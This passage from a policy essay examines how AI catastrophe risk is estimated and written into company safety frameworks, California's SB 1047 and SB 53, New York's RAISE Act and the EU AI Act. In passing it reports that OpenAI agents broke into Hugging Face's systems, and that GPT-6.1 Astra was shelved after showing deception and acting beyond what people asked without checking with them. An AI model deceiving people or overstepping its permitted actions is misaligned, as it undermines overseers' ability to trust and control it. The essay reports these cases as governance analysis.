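It is hard to tell how likely the committee thought an existential catastrophe was, though, because a peer who put the risk at one in a million and one who put it at one in twenty could both have signed the sentence. British intelligence analysts use a published yardstick on which "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90 percent and "almost certain" means 95 percent or more. On that scale, the committee's words would leave a 10 to 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years. That is as high as the estimates of some of the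 most worried researchers, and the committee can hardly have meant it.

The British government avoids this problem by scoring risks in ranges. For its *National Risk Register*, the public version of a classified assessment, it scores the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger from 1 to 5. The likelihood scores correspond to ranges: below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, and above 25 percent. An impact score of 5 covers events that kill more than 1,000 people. Officials don't have to choose between 6 and 20 percent, because both score 4 for likelihood, but a tenfold change in an estimate will change the score unless both estimates are below 0.2 percent.

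AI has no such score because the register scores only acute events, and the 2023 edition classed AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge like climate change or antimicrobial resistance. In 2025 the government moved chronic risks from the register to a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The chronic category suits gradual effects such as the spread of misinformation. It fits less well with a sudden loss of control over an AI system, which would be an acute event and could in principle have its own worst-case scenario and likelihood band.

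The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and Britain's AI Security Institute supported, also gives no overall probability of catastrophe. It said in February 2026 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed about how likely such a loss was. It described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which rules made too early may be ineffective, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed.

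### The case against extinction probabilities

Willis and colleagues declined to produce a probability for AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote AI as Normal Technology, think governments should also disregard the extinction probabilities that other people produce. They start from the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government limits the release of open AI models because of a risk estimate, it owes the companies and users who lose out an explanation of where the estimate came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways a forecaster might explain an estimate, and argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

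The usual way to estimate a risk is to count similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change its estimate by 20 percent. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is relevant to the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

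Forecasters with a reliable theory don't need close precedents. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts. They can extrapolate from these how often large ones occur, and use nuclear test data to estimate how much dust would cause harvests to fail worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a tested model of either.

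That leaves personal judgement, backed by the forecaster's record. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on elections and wars can't show whether that person overestimates the probability of very rare dangers.

To show this, they imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below a floor ε of 1 percent, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times over. Each answers a different set of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only a fraction ε of the questions fall below the floor, and on those the better forecaster gains about ε on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. The average gain over all questions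 is therefore about ε², or 0.0001. After N questions, luck still moves the average score by about √(0.1/N). To be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead, N has to be on the order of

1/ε⁴ = 100,000,000

With the Brier score, another common measure, the number rises to about a trillion.

These totals depend heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out. If those questions also all concerned events with a true probability below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough. Such a tournament would be demanding but possible, so Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "empirically undetectable" is too strong. Their broader point still holds, because a forecaster who proved good at estimating rare floods or bank failures might know nothing useful about AI.

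Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also pushes estimates up, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside reasons why estimates might be too low. In their view, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI.

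They would still let governments use forecasts of measurable milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on those. For extinction risk, they recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they oppose restrictions on AI development.

### Two replies

One reply is that officials can't avoid judging how likely a catastrophe is, and that leaving out the number only makes the judgement harder to check. The Lords committee had to decide that extinction was improbable before it could call the risk a distraction. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a judgement about probabilities when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They add that Lina Khan's 15 percent is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which implies that their threshold is around 0.015 percent.

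Critics of numerical estimates could argue that "5 percent" suggests a measurement nobody has made, while a vague phrase is plainly imprecise. The National Risk Register's bands partly meet this objection. An official who puts a danger in the 1 to 5 percent band makes a claim that others can dispute, but doesn't claim to know the exact probability.

The other reply is that uncertainty about a danger doesn't justify ignoring it. *Converging Risks*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, says that waiting for definitive evidence on AI "may itself carry risks". A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked why, if nobody can estimate the risk, governments should test their policies only against the possibility that it is negligible. Governments could equally ask whether those policies would be good enough if the risk were high.

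The commenter is right that unreliable estimates don't by themselves favour either side. Narayanan and Kapoor lean towards leaving AI development unrestricted because they put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. In the Senate forum, Russell and Bengio had put it on developers instead. A better forecast would settle that disagreement only if it were good enough to persuade both sides.

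### A panel of 272 experts

RAND doubted that surveys of experts could produce credible probabilities for AI, but researchers led by a team from the University of Queensland and MIT later ran a large one. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 specialists over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method. Participants give ratings and reasons anonymously, read one another's answers and may then revise their own. The method is meant to remove disagreements that come only from misunderstanding, while protecting people from pressure to agree with a famous colleague.

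The panel assessed 24 types of risk, from false information to AI-enabled weapons, over the five years to late 2030. For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of severity under two scenarios. In the first, called business as usual, governments and companies continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In the second, they adopt "pragmatic mitigations".

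The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest reported figure was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead developers to release unsafe systems, had 16.6 percent. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10 percent:

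- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- inequality and unemployment
- environmental harm

All 24 remained above 5 percent.

These probabilities are higher than the 5 percent that the median AI Impacts respondent gave for extinction or something comparably bad, even though they cover only five years. Much of the difference probably comes from how this study defines a catastrophe. An AI-related disaster that did as much damage as Hurricane Katrina, more than $100 billion, could count as catastrophic without threatening humanity or even killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to imagine. One expert who answered 15 percent could have been thinking of a stock-market crash, and another who gave the same answer could have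 been thinking of a pandemic.

The probabilities can't be added together, either, because the categories overlap heavily. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The panel's answers imply at least a 21.5 percent chance of one or more catastrophes in five years under business as usual, since that chance can't be lower than the chance of the most likely catastrophe. Because of the overlap, they don't imply anything near 71 percent, which would be the chance (1 − 0.95^24) if the 24 risks were independent and each had exactly a 5 percent chance.

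The published figures are averages, so a few very high answers may have raised them, as in the AI Impacts surveys. For dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent. This interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers may vary much more widely. Many panellists are co-authors of the paper. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or the analysis.

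Saeri and colleagues say their results summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", which is close to what Willis and colleagues said about surveys in general. Saeri and colleagues also describe the 10 percent line as a reference point for comparing risks, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. A government that set a legal trigger at 10 percent would rely on the least stable part of the study. It could more reasonably use the broad ranking to decide which AI risks to examine first, because an error that inflated all 24 estimates equally would leave their order unchanged.

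## Company risk thresholds and California law

In their safety frameworks, AI companies set their own triggers for acting on severe risks, based on what a model can do rather than how likely a disaster is. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to have such frameworks.

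### How a safety framework works

Company frameworks usually start from capability thresholds. Two examples from the spring of 2025 are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's main threshold for weapons is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To reach OpenAI's comparable "High" level, a model must give novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's "Critical" level for biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

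Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully tested. A model met this standard if its effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computation, had risen fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Researchers then ran the full set of tests on a version of the model without safety training, because an attacker might find a way around that training. OpenAI starts with automated tests that have preset warning scores, and can follow them with slower work such as laboratory studies or testing by human experts.

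Senior managers make the decision. At Anthropic, staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" ruled on it before informing the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside experts may give advice, but senior managers at both companies have the final say, and they also want to sell the model.

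A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and until May 2025 it released all its models under ASL-2. If the company could not put the next level in place or find an adequate temporary substitute, its policy required it to withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

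### Where the probability should be

The frameworks contain many numbers. Anthropic expected about 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on ASL-3 security. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches one version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement if it produces a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

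Neither document gives the probability of a catastrophe or the highest probability the company would accept. Anthropic promised to reduce risks to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" them. A critique of the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards against misuse.

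Koessler and colleagues proposed that companies decide how much risk they will accept and use that to set a capability threshold. OpenAI's published criteria don't specify an acceptable level of risk. The company tracks a danger only if it is "plausible", which means that someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm. A pathway would meet this criterion whether its probability was one in a million or one in ten.

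Anthropic may have come closer to using risk estimates. It says it consulted expert forecasters, among others, when choosing which capabilities to prioritise, so a risk estimate could have influenced the list without appearing in the policy. The policy required only one forecast, an "informal" estimate of how far a model's test results might improve before the next round of testing. This is a forecast of capability, though Anthropic said in a footnote that it hoped to make such forecasts good enough for judgements about risk.

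### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, its policy required it to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied this rule on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used that level.

Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections. In the accompanying report, the company explained that Opus 4 did clearly better on key tests than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that in internal tests Opus 4 was more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons.

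Anthropic's new safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous weapons information. The company also offered rewards to people who found ways past them. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file and staff would be more likely to notice.

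No published probability played a part in this decision, but a judgement of probability did, because "unable to rule out" means that the chance was too high to ignore. The reason Anthropic could act without a figure is easier to see with a little algebra. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of the safeguards and B the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth having when

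p × B > C, or p > C/B

Suppose safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm. They are worth having if the probability of that harm is above 0.5 percent. Testers who can't tell whether the probability is 5 or 50 percent don't need to find out, because the decision is the same. A tenfold error would matter only if the two values fell on either side of 0.5 percent, such as 0.1 and 1 percent.

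The burden of proof made Anthropic cautious about the threshold, but the company also controlled what the safeguards had to achieve. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), it widened an exemption in the ASL-3 security standard to cover sophisticated insiders. The exemption had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but an outside regulator would probably have wanted a say in changing a standard just before the company had to meet it.

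### Anthropic changes its commitments

The rule for doubtful cases became harder to follow as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether the risk was high, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

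Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It concluded that this mostly hadn't happened, partly because its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". The federal government had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. So a capability threshold can have the same political weakness as a probability estimate, because people who don't want to act can point to the uncertainty.

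The inequality above may explain why the company kept ASL-3 but gave up its promises about higher levels. Anthropic said ASL-3 had come at a reasonable cost. The next levels might require defences against the most capable state intelligence agencies, and Anthropic thought one company might be unable to build them. When the cost C is that large, the break-even probability is no longer tiny, and "we can't rule it out" is no longer a sufficient reason to adopt the safeguards. Nobody has a good estimate of p, though one would be most useful in this case.

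Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay development if it builds a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

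Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with published safety goals, which it grades itself on, and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models. These reports must assess the "overall level of risk" and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy doesn't require the reports to express that level as a number.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. It also warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had already adopted a related exception in 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and judges that the overall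 risk would not meaningfully increase.

### Astra and GPT-6.1

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

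OpenAI paused activities on Astra that fell short of stricter security requirements and let others continue. Its 2025 framework required a halt for models that reach Critical. The framework had no rule like Anthropic's, which treats a threshold as crossed when it is unclear whether a model has crossed it, so the Safety Advisory Group had room for judgement. The framework also required extra safeguards for models that OpenAI expected to reach Critical, and the company added them.

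OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring systems used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity they monitored.

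It is harder to say how much of this the threshold caused, because OpenAI also cited a recent incident in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI tightened much of its security immediately after that incident. But the threshold did lead to at least one measure. After the finding of 7 August, OpenAI began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, whereas it had previously required such monitoring only for training and testing. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September, so the threshold seems to have led to more safeguards and some delay, but not a lasting stop.

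Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported the cancellation, OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had also gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them.

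This is strong evidence that OpenAI will sometimes turn down revenue for safety reasons, but weaker evidence that published thresholds bind the company. The three categories OpenAI tracked in its 2025 framework were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI included deception as a subject for research and as something to check when judging safeguards, but set no High or Critical level for it. The "bar" that GPT-6.1 failed was therefore at least partly internal, so outsiders could not have used it to predict the decision. OpenAI gave no probability of harm for it either. The commercial loss was also limited, since the company had launched three other GPT-6 models that month and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

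### A limit on how well a model predicts text

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that outsiders could check more easily. His measure is perplexity, which Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes as a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. For a text of N pieces, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next at position i. Then

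loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to 1/2, the perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and developers have found that models with a lower loss tend to be more capable in general.

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5, although they would show competitors where the company stood. He wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that concern, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Under these measures, each company would commit not to pass an agreed level until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a certain milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports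 that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, called for companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards required before each step up.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published the company's figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He also argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Developers measure loss after the first stage of training, before they use reinforcement learning to teach the model to write code or solve science problems. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss, put the computing power it had saved into the second stage, and produce a far more capable model without passing the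 limit.

Perplexity is still probably a better measure of capability than the amount of computation. A commenter whom Mowshowitz identifies with METR, which evaluates AI models, made this case, arguing that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A compute limit would miss that progress, while a limit on loss would catch the part that shows up in the first stage of training.

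Both companies want to measure the pace of development in other ways. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. OpenAI has said it will push for international standards on when development should slow or stop. None of these is a risk estimate. No one knows what chance of catastrophe corresponds to a given loss, so the companies would have to choose the limit by judgement, or first estimate how the danger changes as the loss falls. As of early December they had not agreed on a limit.

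### SB 1047 and its figures

California's legislature had already tried to set a limit by law. Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor each year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from causes such as AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, and other harms of comparable severity.

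The compute figure came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at roughly 2 × 10^25, so the threshold was about five times higher and covered no existing models. Wiener added the cost figure while the legislature was considering the bill, to reassure start-ups and universities that the bill wouldn't affect them.

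The bill covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. In 2024 much the same models met both conditions. A leading AI chip of the time could perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. But computing gets cheaper every year. If the price halved, the same training run would cost $70 million and the bill would no longer cover it. The bill let a state agency revise the compute threshold from 2027, but allowed the $100 million threshold to change only with inflation.

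None of these figures depended on how likely a catastrophe was. "Unreasonable risk" did require a judgement of likelihood, but the bill left developers, and eventually courts, to decide whether, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance was unreasonable.

### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) said a key question was whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He thought a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

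Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. A survey of researchers' opinions would probably not have satisfied him. He cited with approval the work of the federal AI Safety Institute, which was writing guidance on national security risks, and of state agencies studying threats to California's infrastructure.

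Newsom's criticism of compute as a measure of danger was sound, but a regulator still needs some way to decide which models to test, and he offered no alternative. A high-risk setting is a good guide to some harms, such as those from a faulty medical system, but a model that helps someone design a pathogen is dangerous wherever that person uses it. RAND's researchers were about to conclude in their federal assessment that nobody could reliably measure the actual risk of AI catastrophe.

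Newsom had other reasons to veto the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress. He began his veto message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he warned against curtailing innovation. He may have cared about the quality of the thresholds, but a governor who only wanted to avoid driving away an industry could have written the same message. The veto suggests that a poorly grounded number gives opponents something to attack, but it is weaker evidence that a well-grounded one would have saved the bill.

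### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise on rules for frontier AI. Their final report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It cited AI companies' own test results as evidence that the danger of novices using AI to make weapons had grown since the March draft. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards a few weeks before the final report. Test results too ambiguous to show that a model had crossed a threshold could still support a disclosure law.

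Wiener expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, in line with the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The two bills differ as follows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Developers covered | Any developer of such a model | Main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue |
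| Harm threshold | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Bar on release | If there is an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | None |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

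SB 53 kept the figure of 10^26 even though President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. The revenue figure replaced training cost as the way to protect small companies. It is more reliable because a start-up that trains one expensive model stays exempt from the main duties. SB 53 contains no explanation of the 50 people or the $1 billion, but the two figures are roughly consistent, since US agencies value preventing a death at about $13 million, or $650 million for 50 deaths.

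None of the figures in SB 53 seems to depend on a survey of AI researchers, though a committee analysis or a witness at a hearing may quote one. The compute figure has a documented origin elsewhere, the cost and revenue figures concern which companies can bear the burden, and the harm figures measure severity. If the median researcher had put the chance of extinction at 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, SB 53 would almost certainly contain the same numbers.

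The compute threshold quickly became outdated. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On a plain reading, those models are not "frontier models" under SB 53, although Anthropic remains covered if it has trained at least one model above the threshold. Newsom's warning about relying on size applies to SB 53 as well as to the bill he vetoed.

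### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. That version was closer to SB 1047. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

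Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the bar on release, adopted the $500 million revenue test and cut the fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The casualty threshold changed from 100 to California's 50 because Hochul and the technology industry wanted states to have matching rules and California had acted first, not because of new evidence about AI.

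Illinois has since adopted the same model. Companies that operate nationwide can follow matching laws more cheaply, and legislators can defend an existing text more easily than a new one. A number can therefore spread from state to state without anyone reconsidering it, as happened when 10^26 spread from a federal order to California and New York.

### What the law adds when companies set the thresholds

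SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they apply safeguards. The state doesn't set or approve the thresholds, but developers must follow their frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers.

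This gives legal force to promises that were previously voluntary and makes companies choose carefully which ones to put in the document. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its Responsible Scaling Policy for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and handles SB 53's definition in a separate compliance framework. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework notes that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

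OpenAI's newer document, the Frontier Governance Framework, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The company's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as starting at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be a catastrophe under the newer framework but fall well short of severe harm under the 2025 one. In this case, the legislature's choice of number made OpenAI plan for smaller disasters than the company had chosen to focus on.

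Anthropic says that voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped inform the laws in California and New York. The laws resemble those frameworks, which makes the claim believable and helps explain why the laws are mild. Legislators took a practice that the leading companies already followed and required the rest to follow it too. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties, so bad publicity is probably a stronger incentive to comply.

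The law may also discourage ambitious promises. A developer that commits to pausing at a precise test score breaks the law if it carries on past that score, but one that commits to "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to catch. The same applies to probabilities. If a company wrote that it wouldn't release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, SB 53 would oblige it to keep its word. The law doesn't reward a company for being so specific, and it gives the attorney general no power to lower a threshold he thinks is far too high.

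## Probability in the EU AI Act

California's law describes the likelihood of a catastrophe only in words, but the European Union's AI Act includes probability in its central definition, that of risk. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and its severity, which is close to the formula for an expected loss. Most of the Act can be applied without anyone estimating a probability, even though the definition seems to imply that somebody must.

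### Lists of uses

The Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a short list of practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work. It imposes duties on a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as helping judges interpret the law, and on AI in some products that EU safety law already covers. It places few requirements on most other systems.

Legislators decided which uses belonged on each list without publishing a calculation. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for calculating risk in any document from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. The Commission said in the impact assessment that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

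If AI tools for judges became ten times less likely to cause harm, they would stay on the high-risk list. Probability matters in three narrower provisions:

- A provider can take a listed system out of the high-risk category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk.
- A provider of a high-risk system must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level.
- The Commission can add a use to the list only if it is at least as risky as the uses already there.

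None of these provisions includes a figure, and in two of them the company makes the estimate. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), amendments to the Act also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Gasiola and colleagues interpret the lists as a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator asks how bad a harm would be and considers its likelihood only if the harm is serious enough. For example, the Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how often the technology causes harm.

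Putting severity first avoids a weakness of relying on expected losses. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people has an expected loss of one death a year, the same as a machine that kills one person every year. A regulator who looked only at expected deaths would treat them alike, though most people would want the first to get much more attention. But a regulator who puts severity first may never examine a small harm that happens very often.

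### One in a million, a billion times

The Act also doesn't specify which event the probability should describe. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance of harm from a single interaction with an AI system is usually low, while the chance that some interaction causes harm during a year can be much higher. They give no figures, but it is easy to supply some. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms the user in one conversation in a million, and people have a billion conversations with it in a year. Then

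expected harms per year = 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000

If each of a billion conversations independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000,000, or almost exactly 1. The provider could truthfully report a probability of 0.0001 percent per conversation or nearly 100 percent across all of them. The expected number of harms, one thousand, would be more useful to a regulator than either probability.

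The choice also affects how systems compare. A specialised tool that harms someone in one conversation in 100,000 is ten times as dangerous per conversation as the chatbot. But if people have only 10,000 conversations with it a year, it harms someone once a decade on average.

A provider that wants a low classification has an incentive to pick the version that gives one, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". It could also collect very little data. If its testers see no harm in 10,000 conversations, the observed rate and the calculated risk are both zero. But when testers see no harm in n conversations, the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval is about 3/n, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 harms over a billion conversations. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million conversations without harm.

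Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. A rule requiring companies to report the upper end of the range would also help, because a company could then lower its reported risk only by testing more. The Commission could issue such a rule before the high-risk duties begin.

### Where the 10^25 threshold came from

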